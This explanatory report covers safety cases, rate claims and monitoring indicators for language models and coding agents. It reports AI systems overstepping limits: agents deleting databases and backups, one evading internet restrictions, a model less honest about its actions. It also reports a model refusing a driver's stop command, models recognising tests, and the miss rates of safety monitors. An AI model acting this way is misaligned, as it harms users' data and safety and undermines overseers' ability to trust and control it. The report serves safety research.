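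*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive responses to prompts drawn from a defined mathematical distribution. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, searches similar prompts for ones that produce more extreme responses, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps. It can work with as few as 200 evaluations and needs no access to the model's internals. But the estimates vary substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues present them as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

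### Language models in the driving seat

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, applied the car standards directly to language models in June 2026. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a driver speaks a command, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model selects a script to control the car. In a laboratory, they tested four models with 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking.

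They analysed slow responses under ISO 21448. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action. A car travelling at 50 miles an hour covers about 41 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds, long enough for the car to travel more than two kilometres.

For behaviour that conflicts with human intentions, they turned to ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recognition software returned an empty transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 then selected a left lane change.

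Both cases also fit ISO 21448's causal model. The empty transcript is a triggering condition, acting without an instruction is the insufficiency, and the lane change is the hazardous behaviour. The refusal is a hazardous omission, like the car's failure to drop back from an icy truck. Engineers may not need a separate value-alignment category to analyse such failures, although it can help them decide how to correct one.

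The car maker has fewer ways to make that correction in a language model than in its own software, because it usually buys the model from another company and cannot change its training. It can choose a different model, restrict what the model controls or add checks around it.

Feakins and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen, so the results do not provide a failure rate. Thirty commands without a refusal would only show that a model refuses at most about 10% of the time. The models chose the same script as a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but this does not measure accuracy because the rule itself makes mistakes, such as changing lanes in response to "Please speed up".

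### Obstacles to a scenario-based rate

The ISO standard excludes deliberate abuse, which is much of what worries people about language models. It covers a patient who trusts a wrong dose, but not someone who tricks the assistant into ordering drugs for resale. A developer can still claim a rate for ordinary and careless use, and make a separate claim about attacks, such as how much expert effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Combining the two would be misleading because attackers adapt. If someone publishes a working trick, a trigger that almost never occurred may appear thousands of times a day, even though the model hasn't changed.

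A general assistant also lacks a narrow operational design domain. The standard does not require one, since ISO lists the domain of a level 5 car as "Unlimited", but testing a representative sample is much harder without boundaries. McDermid and colleagues note that a humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. They add that even an electric car motor is hard to analyse apart from its use, since one design may drive a single wheel and another a whole axle.

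Developers can respond by making the claim about a product instead of the model, as with the prescription assistant. For a general chatbot, they can define the domain by its traffic, for example as conversations like those sampled in March. Williams and colleagues accept that their forecasts depend on the sampled traffic. A claim limited to such traffic would lapse when the traffic changes, perhaps because the assistant gains a new tool or users begin to trust it with harder tasks.

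Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI reports that such recognition has influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Replay therefore removes most of the obvious clues, although a model could still notice a test without mentioning it.

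Replay helps least with the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once per 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, so developers must still test for the most serious behaviours with artificial scenarios, which models can recognise.

Conversations can also fail together, as taxis running the same software can, because they may all use copies of the same model. McDermid and colleagues call this common mode failure. A bad update could make the assistant give a false confirmation to every patient whose order times out that evening. Developers can limit the damage by releasing updates to a small share of users first, but they must still count related failures as one episode, as with the taxis.

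Copies also make poor safeguards for each other. Suppose the assistant makes one error in 1,000 replies and a checking model misses one error in 100. If the failures are independent, one reply in 100,000 contains an error that the checker misses. If the checker is a copy that misses half of the assistant's errors, the rate rises to one reply in 2,000. The developer should measure how often both fail together, or use a different kind of check. For the prescription assistant, a simple program could compare each confirmation with the pharmacy's records.

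Finally, the harm may occur long after the session. The patient may discover the missing medicine a week later, which the conversation will not show. Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, so they measured behaviour but not its consequences. A developer can also grade replies to support a claimed maximum rate of false confirmations, then follow up affected patients to estimate how often a false confirmation leads to an injury. If 300 such patients all avoid serious injury, the probability that a false confirmation leads to one is at most about one in 100, with 95% confidence.

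This approach works less well for harm that builds up gradually. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over months of conversations in which every reply seems acceptable. Grading individual replies could miss the problem, so the developer would need to count exposure in user-months and study how the same people fare over time.

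## Applying safety arguments and indicators to language models

Suppose the developer of the prescription assistant grades 300,000 test sessions and finds no false confirmations. The zero-failure bound is then one false confirmation per 100,000 sessions, at 95% confidence. A pharmacy that buys the assistant wants to know whether that bound will hold for its own patients next month. The calculation cannot show this, so the developer needs an argument that connects the test results to the assistant's use at the pharmacy.

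### A small tree of claims

- The assistant gives at most one false confirmation per 100,000 sessions.
  - The test measured the rate correctly.
    - The test sessions resembled those of real patients.
    - The graders notice false confirmations.
  - The result still applies to the service.
    - The deployed version is the one that the developer tested.
    - Someone acts in time when a measurement crosses its threshold.

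The assistant makes this mistake when the system times out, so the test sessions needed a realistic number of timeouts. At one per 1,000 sessions, the test contained about 300 timeouts. If the pharmacy's system times out once per 250 sessions, the same test supports a limit of only one false confirmation per 25,000 sessions.

To check the graders, the developer can plant known false confirmations among the transcripts. If the graders find 90 out of 100, their true detection rate could be as low as 83.6%, at 95% confidence. That weakens the original limit to about one per 84,000 sessions. Because the new limit relies on two estimates, its confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

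OpenAI checked a monitor for long-running AI agents in a similar way, by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI had already noticed, but little evidence about kinds nobody had noticed, because the set could not have included them.

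The deployed version includes the model and its instructions, tools and settings. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control all of these. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can update a model without notice. The developer of the prescription assistant could ask its supplier for a version that won't change, or repeat its 370 staged timeouts regularly to look for changes.

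The last claim in the tree is about people and procedures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's activity. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models with tools. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so nearly all of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

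The longer a fault goes uncorrected, the more people it affects. If the prescription assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day, about 100 of them time out. An update that made it falsely confirm the order in every one of those sessions would mislead about four patients in an hour, or about 100 if nobody acted for a day.

### Proposals for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to write safety cases for "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. Each case would state its scope, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them and the evidence for those arguments. Reviewers would assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinced them otherwise.

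In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a system is unacceptable if it has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Showing by observation that a system is below this limit would take about 30 million years without such an event. They instead sketch an inability argument, that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and testers show that the system lacks them. Such an argument may be a good reason to release a model, but the one in 10 million figure is a target that does not follow from any of the tests. The developer still has to explain how the test results relate to it.

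Buhl and colleagues cite Koopman's work on vehicles when they recommend tracking measurements after release. For example, if a safety case assumes a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the share it refuses in use. Adding a threshold would turn this measurement into an SPI.

Buhl and colleagues also want developers to state in advance when a safety case expires. Their example allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software around the model, along with some further training. If the system improves more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case. The example describes a hypothetical model, and they do not claim that their argument would be sound for a real one.

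*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, brought SPIs over from vehicles more directly. Cârlan also wrote the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework with Wagner. Like the "live" safety case that she and Wagner want for vehicles, a dynamic safety case links its claims to current measurements. Lee and colleagues build on this idea but describe the existing work on dynamic safety management as conceptual.

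*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) comes from safety engineering. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the argument covers the whole system. For the prescription assistant, it would have to include the pharmacy's software and what patients do after reading a confirmation.

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, published a more detailed method in January 2026. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case for AI can use, and provide templates for combining them. Earlier templates for autonomous vehicles are among their starting points. They also describe four reusable patterns of argument, for these situations:

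- Testers discover what a system can do only after its developer has trained it.
- There is no agreed set of correct answers to test against.
- The system keeps changing after release.
- Someone has to decide whether a measured risk is below an acceptable threshold.

Lee and colleagues apply the method to a real AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a good example of a task without agreed correct answers. The usual solution is to compare the system with the people or software already doing the work, but they note that nobody formally certified those either. Suppose human staff wrongly reject 2% of valid tenders. Showing that the AI does no worse would support a limit of 2%, but would not show that 2% is acceptable.

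One case study can show that people can fill in the templates for a real system, but testing whether the resulting safety case predicts failures would require a record of the system in use. Lee and colleagues also propose software that government bodies or accredited outsiders could use to check a safety case, and a registry where they could follow changes between versions. UL 4600's assessor does similar work, but in private.

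### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) that work on frontier safety cases had borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering without enough of the method. They list 13 papers and company policies as examples, including the paper by Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and Habli also worked on the study of language models that control cars.

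Their main objection is that most frontier safety cases are made after the model is finished, by arguing that tests have not found it to be dangerous. Aviation engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. They test engines against bird strikes, but the tests are only one part of the argument.

A developer who starts the safety case just before release may have missed the chance to choose a safer design. The prescription assistant's developer, for example, could let the model write each confirmation, then test thousands of timeouts to see how often the confirmation is wrong. The developer could instead have a simple program display the pharmacy's reply, which removes most of the hazard because the model never confirms an order.

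Feakins and colleagues also object to the structure of some of the arguments. In a template about whether a model could help with cyberattacks, test evidence sits directly beneath a claim of no risk, with no argument connecting them. The prescription developer would make the same mistake by putting its 300,000 clean sessions directly under the top claim and leaving out the claims about patients and graders.

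Feakins and colleagues also criticise definitions of harm. One influential paper considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. The narrow definition also makes rates harder to estimate, because it leaves out smaller failures that may be common enough to count.

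Feakins and colleagues then sketch a safety case of their own, as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazardous events:

- The model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

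For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control. For weapons, the developer cannot remove all the relevant information from its training data, so it trains the model on human preferences, which is an imperfect safeguard, and teaches it to reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, a named person or organisation decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

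This sketch covers more of a model's life than pre-release tests do, but its evidence comes from published research on various systems. Like the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, it has not been tried on a real deployment. It is also little help with rates. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training reduced scheming by models from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those are test rates, so the developer would also need to know how often similar situations arise in use.

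They also see a problem with extreme harms such as human extinction. If the possible severity is effectively infinite, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They instead recommend the ALARP principle, which can guide a decision but does not produce a maximum rate.

Some of the criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief. Lee and colleagues see a larger break with traditional practice, because older safety cases depend on predictable systems with fixed specifications. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier models.

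In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risks and that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence throughout development. For a rate claim, the developer needs both the evidence and an argument for why it applies, although someone else could write the argument.

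### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI published guidelines for making frontier training safer on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that they cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Models must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release.

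A reviewer familiar with UL 4600 would first look for the level of risk that OpenAI considers acceptable. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, outlines the September guidelines, and the outline includes no maximum rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI has published six reports on misaligned behaviour, including cases where models hid mistakes from users. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI warned readers not to treat the reports as evidence of how often misalignment happens. To estimate a rate from such reports, a reader would need to know how many sessions OpenAI searched and what share of the incidents it found.

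OpenAI does use thresholds. Its September guidelines recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise when someone is testing them, and its 30-minute rule links an alert to a pause. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds called High and Critical, and OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. These thresholds determine when a model needs more protection, but they don't limit how often the protected model may fail.

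The guidelines also provide for evidence against release, including written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why. These could serve the same purpose as the defeaters in a vehicle safety case. Thezvi considers the list a good aspiration but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, much as safety engineers treat near misses.

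The guidelines are weaker than UL 4600 on independent assessment. Thezvi reports that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist give approval, and he would add the board and members of the technical staff. UL 4600 allows an assessor to work for the developer, but a research lead who approves their own project is not independent of it. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

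OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its task without permission. A developer can justify withholding a model because it did worse than its predecessor, without setting an absolute limit on the failure rate. Doing better than the predecessor is a weaker reason for release, because the predecessor may not have been safe enough.

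Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has published sketches of parts of a safety case. Like other developers, Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues compare these cards to the hazard logs that safety engineers keep, and see them as an implicit way of accepting residual risk. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, a collection of results is not a safety case until the developer explains why the results are sufficient. A system card could provide evidence for the lower claims in the prescription tree, but a reviewer would still need the claims, the thresholds and the facts that would prove the claims wrong.

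Assessors also lack a common standard for judging developers. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the main obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI, because engineers in other industries derive detailed safety requirements from such standards. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

### Four indicators for a deployed assistant

The developer of the prescription assistant could monitor its claims with four SPIs. The table is based on 100,000 sessions a day, which would produce about 700 timeouts a week.

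| Indicator | Threshold for action | Claim it can show to be false | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmations that graders find after timeouts | 13 or more in a week | At most one timeout in 100 leads to a false confirmation | A new model words its confirmations in a way that the graders miss |
| Share of sessions that time out | More than one in 1,000 | Timeouts are as rare as in the test | New pharmacies have systems that fail in other ways |
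| Share of sessions outside the claimed domain | More than one in 100 | Users resemble those in the test | A parent orders for a child from an adult's account |
| Share of planted false confirmations that graders find | Below 90% | Graders notice false confirmations | The planted examples come from an older model |

The first indicator benefits from the assistant's heavy use. At the claimed limit, the developer would expect seven false confirmations a week. If the graders find them all, an alarm set at 13 or more gives a false alarm in just under 3% of weeks and misses a tripled rate in about 2%. A taxi company that counts rare crashes would have to wait far longer to get both error rates this low.

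But the graders will not find them all. Suppose they normally catch 90% of false confirmations, then an update changes the assistant's wording and they catch only 45%. If the same update doubles false confirmations from seven a week to 14, the graders will still find about six. The fourth indicator can reveal the problem only if the developer plants examples in the new model's wording.

A change of users can cause failures that neither of the first two indicators detects. Suppose a tenth of the sessions now come from new pharmacies whose system never times out but rejects one order in 100 with an unfamiliar code, which the assistant mistakes for success. Patients now receive 100 extra false confirmations a day, when the claim allows only one. The timeout rate has fallen, and the graders miss the false confirmations because they check only timed-out sessions. The developer should therefore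 also check a random sample of all sessions.

The threshold for the third indicator has to depend on how often the assistant fails outside its domain. If it fails 20 times as often there, allowing 1% of sessions to fall outside the domain raises the overall failure rate by 19%. Software that sorts sessions by language and type of order would catch a request in French, but probably not the parent ordering for a child.

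A gradual release can hide a bad model's failures in the average. Suppose the old version fails at the claimed limit, and the developer gives 5% of sessions to a new version that fails ten times as often. The expected total rises from seven false confirmations a week to about ten, which is still below the threshold. The new version accounts for about 3.5 of these, ten times its 0.35 share of the limit. To count each version's failures separately, the developer needs to record which version handled each session, as UL 4600 requires for vehicles.

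A safeguard can also hide a decline in the model's performance. If a program checks each confirmation against the pharmacy's records and blocks the false ones, patients may see no errors while the model gets worse. The developer should also count the blocked confirmations, because they would reach patients if the program failed.

Reports from outside are another check on the graders. The Standard notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after third parties had made them public. For the prescription assistant, patients who complain about missing medicines can help the developer estimate how many false confirmations its graders miss. Suppose that the graders find 60 in a month, patients report 20, and ten appear in both groups. The graders found half of the cases that patients reported, so if the two groups are independent, they probably found about half of all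 cases:

estimated total = 60 × 20 / 10 = 120

The independence assumption is doubtful, since graders and patients may both notice the obvious mistakes and overlook the same subtle ones. If so, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and the true total is above 120.

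## A worked rate claim for a deployed coding assistant

In this fictional example, a software company sells a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a customer's computer. Customers run 10 million sessions a month, and the company wants to publish an upper limit on how often the agent permanently destroys their data. The findings attributed to named sources are real.

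### Defining the failure

ISO 21448 would not count lost data as harm. Putze and colleagues explain that the standard takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, which covers only injury to people. The company uses the broader definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which includes damage to property, and defines the harm as permanent loss of user data.

The hazardous behaviour is a destructive command, one that deletes or overwrites data the user did not ask the agent to touch. Such a command does not always cause the harm. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted a website's servers and backups during a migration. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the cloud provider restored the data. The company would count this as hazardous behaviour but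 not as harm.

Deciding what lies outside a request is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic built a classifier to block such actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

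The company therefore treats a destructive command as within the request only if the user named the data to delete or overwrite. Clicking "approve" is not enough. Otherwise, the company could lower its failure rate by showing more approval prompts, even if customers lost just as much data. A session with several destructive commands outside the request counts as one failure.

### Setting the scope

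The claim has to name both the model and the software around it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products 500 harmless tasks that left room for overstepping, such as tidying a folder that contained the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The tasks were designed to expose overstepping, so these percentages are not rates in normal use, but they show that the rate can vary widely even when the model stays the same.

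Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that every reported case of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox to limit what the agent could reach. Nobody reported how many sessions ran in each mode, so the cases do not provide a rate, but they are a good reason to make a separate claim for each mode. The company limits its claim to standard mode, in which the agent can change only the project folder and the services the customer has connected. The claim also excludes deliberate attacks.

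### From the harm to the test limits

The company sets its criterion at one session in a million with permanent data loss, which allows ten such sessions a month. It has to justify this figure, perhaps by comparing it with how often programmers destroy their own data.

It then estimates that at most 5% of destructive commands outside the request cause permanent loss. The limit on the behaviour is therefore:

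(1 / 1,000,000) / 0.05 = 20 / 1,000,000

Backups have to provide most of the protection behind the 5%, because users rarely stop a bad command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real customers may be more careful, but the company does not rely on that.

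To test the 5% figure, engineers run destructive commands on copies of typical customer systems and try to recover the data. The copies must include the backups, with the same access rights as the originals. In OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), one agent deleted both the database and its backups, so the backups offered no independent protection.

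The company allots half of the 20 commands to triggers on its list and half to everything else. For simplicity, the only trigger on the list is the user editing files while the agent is working. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions in this situation. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

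In the company's logs, 70 of 100,000 sessions contain such an edit, which supports a limit of one session in 1,000. The agent may then fail in at most 1% of those sessions:

(10 / 1,000,000) / (1 / 1,000) = 1%

Czarnecki and Kuwajima allocate a car's crash limit to different road conditions in the same way.

The claim now depends on four limits. The company wants 95% confidence overall, so it allows each limit a 1.25% chance of error. For a test without failures, the required number of trials is −ln(0.0125), or 4.382, divided by the limit.

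| What the company must show | Limit | Evidence, at 98.75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of destructive commands that cause permanent loss | 5% | 88 staged commands without a permanent loss |
| Share of sessions with the listed trigger | 1 in 1,000 | 70 in 100,000 logged sessions |
| Share of triggered sessions with a destructive command | 1% | 439 triggered trials without a failure |
| Sessions with a destructive command from any other cause | 10 per million | About 438,000 representative sessions without such a failure |

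Together, the limits give the original criterion:

(1/1,000 × 1% + 10/1,000,000) × 5% = 1/1,000,000

Testing the harm directly would take about 3 million sessions without a permanent loss to reach 95% confidence. Customers run that many in nine days, but an agent exactly at the criterion would destroy about three customers' data in that time. The company can run the 438,000 sessions on copies before release.

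The company could run a shorter test by ignoring triggers and counting all destructive commands together. It would then have only two limits to show, each with a 2.5% chance of error. About 184,000 sessions without a destructive command would be enough, along with somewhat fewer staged commands. The company accepts the longer test because it wants to know which part of the claim fails when something changes.

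A failure in the 438,000 sessions does not count against the last limit if the listed trigger caused it, so an engineer might be tempted to blame an awkward failure on that trigger. To prevent this, the company decides in advance that a failure can be attributed to the trigger only if the log shows a user edit in the affected files before the destructive command.

A longer list of triggers would also require more testing. With five triggers, each present in one session in 1,000, the company would have 12 limits to show, and each trigger would be allowed only two commands per million. The company would need about 2,740 clean trials per trigger, or 13,700 in all, plus about 548,000 representative sessions. It therefore makes sense to group triggers that have the same cause.

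### Running the tests

The wording of the test requests can hide how often the assistant does things the user didn't permit. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the user permitted. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included this statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in their larger, more varied benchmark. Because wording can affect the result, the company writes its test requests the way its customers do, including vague ones such as "tidy this up".

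Checking only whether the agent completed its task would miss many failures. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often crossed boundaries while appearing to succeed. On system tasks, up to 53% of runs made changes to the working environment that the task did not call for, such as installing extra software.

Qu and colleagues recorded the agent's shell commands and the file edits it made without the shell, and compared the files before and after each run. In a sample of 50 runs, their automatic rules caught every case that a human reviewer considered overstepping, but about a quarter of the runs the rules flagged were false alarms. The company uses the same approach and adds simulated cloud services, because deleting a remote database leaves the local files unchanged. If the company's checks missed half of the failures, 438,000 clean sessions would support a limit no lower than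 20 per million for unlisted triggers.

Even an agent whose true failure rates are a tenth of the limits in both the triggered trials and the representative sessions has only a 42% chance of getting through both without a failure. Allowing one failure in each raises the chance to 75%, but requires 639 trials and about 638,000 sessions. The company has to choose between these two plans before testing starts. If a zero-failure test produces a failure, Betschinske and colleagues advise starting a new test, and modifying the system first if the failure is serious enough.

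### The claim as published

In this example, the agent passes the zero-failure tests, and the company publishes the following statement:

> With 95% confidence, the coding agent permanently destroys user data, through a command outside the user's request, in at most one session per million. This claim covers model version 4.2 with tool version 7.1, in standard mode, for the kinds of work customers did in the month before testing. It does not cover full-access mode or deliberate attacks. The claim depends on four limits, each with 98.75% confidence. At most 5% of such commands cause permanent loss (none of 88 staged commands did). Users edit files while the agent works in at most one session in 1,000 (70 of 100,000 logged sessions). The agent issues such a command in at most 1% of those sessions (none in 439 trials). It issues one for other reasons in at most ten sessions per million (none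 in 438,203 test sessions). The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the tests resemble normal use and that our checks found every failure in the tests. We will withdraw the claim if users edit files while the agent works in more than one session in 1,000 on any day, if our detector reports 120 or more such commands in a month, if the detector catches fewer than half of the commands we plant, if customers confirm 17 or more permanent losses in a month, or if we change the model or tools without repeating the affected tests.

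With this information, an outsider can recalculate the result, although they still have to trust the counts. The company should also publish its rule for deciding what falls outside a request, with examples.

### Choosing a threshold for monitoring

At the limit of 20 per million, the agent would issue 200 destructive commands outside users' requests each month. The company's detector catches about half of them, so it would report about 100. The company uses this monthly count as a safety performance indicator, with a threshold of 120. If the rate is exactly at the limit, the indicator raises a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate is 50% above the limit, it fails to raise an alarm in less than 1% of months.

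As with the taxis' crashes, a single report does not show the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* distinguishes SPIs from monitors that shut a system down. The company may still want to block each dangerous command it detects in time, and it should count the blocked commands too.

The detection rate is the weakest number here. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. Commands that engineers plant may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the company assumes its detector catches only half. If the detector catches only a quarter, it would report about 100 dangerous commands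 in a month when the agent issued 400.

Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those that used its automatic checks, it found that 2.4% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The share among all sessions could be very different, so flagged sessions, like OpenAI's incident reports, do not provide a rate by themselves.

### When a tool update breaks the claim

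Three months after release, the company updates the agent's editor so that it saves users' changes automatically. Many customers used to type while the agent was working but save only afterwards. Now their edits reach the files during the run, and the listed trigger becomes ten times as common. Its limit rises from one session in 1,000 to one in 100, and the bound on harm becomes:

(1/100 × 1% + 10/1,000,000) × 5% = 5.5/1,000,000

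The bound is now 55 permanent losses a month, 5.5 times the criterion of ten. The model has not changed, and the old test results are still correct for the old version.

The problem appears first in the trigger count. Before the update, users made an edit during the run in about 230 sessions a day, below the limit of about 330. The update raises that number to about 2,300, and the company can see the change within an hour. It could have caught the problem before the full release by first giving the update to 1% of customers for a day. About 23 of those customers' 3,300 sessions would have contained the trigger, compared with a limit of about three.

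The count of destructive commands rises much more slowly. If the agent fails as often as the limits allow, the detector will report 550 commands a month, and the count will reach the threshold of 120 in about a week. By then, about 12 sessions could have ended in permanent loss.

The count may also never reach the threshold. If the agent actually fails in 0.1% of triggered sessions, and other causes lead to two destructive commands per million sessions, the detector's monthly reports would rise from about 14 to 45. Ratiu and colleagues recommend watching for trends as well as violations, and a tripling would stand out. The true rate of harm could still be below the criterion, but the published argument would no longer support the claim, and the company would have to withdraw the claim until new evidence replaced the old.

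The quickest remedy is to undo the update. If the company wants to keep it, it has to review all four limits:

- **Trigger frequency.** The company measures it again. If the new limit is one session in 100, the agent may fail in at most 0.1% of triggered sessions.
- **Failures after the trigger.** Showing the 0.1% limit takes 4,383 triggered trials without a failure, ten times as many as before. The 439 old trials do not count, because they used the old editor.
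- **Permanent loss.** The mix of destructive commands has changed. Suppose that 10% of commands after a user edit cause permanent loss, because fresh edits have no backup, compared with 3% of other commands. With the actual failure rates above, the average would rise from 4.8% to 8.4%, so the company has to stage the commands again in the new proportions.
- **Other causes.** Automatic saving might create triggers that nobody has listed. The company repeats the 438,000 sessions unless it can show that the update affects nothing else.

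### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the following questions to check a similar claim. Each one refers to a step in the example.

| Step | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the failure | Would two people agree on whether a given command counts? | User approval turns a failure into a success |
| Setting the scope | Does the claim name the model, tools, permissions and users? | It names only the model |
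| Choosing the criterion | Why is this rate of harm acceptable? | The company chose it after seeing the results |
| Estimating the share that causes harm | Does the evidence come from this system, including its backups? | The estimate assumes that users will stop bad commands |
| Dividing the limit | Do the shares for all triggers, listed and unlisted, stay within the total? | Engineers decide after a failure which share it belongs to |
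| Combining the confidence | Do the chances of error add up to no more than 5%? | Each limit has 95% confidence, and so does the overall claim |
| Running the tests | Do the requests resemble real ones, and do the checks find hidden damage? | The company does not disclose failed or abandoned tests |
| Publishing the claim | Can an outsider recalculate the rate and see what would disprove it? | The claim gives a rate without counts or conditions for withdrawal |
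| Monitoring | How many reports would the detector produce at the limit? | Nobody has measured what it misses |
| Updating the system | Which limits could the latest change affect? | The company repeats only the tests that are cheap to run |
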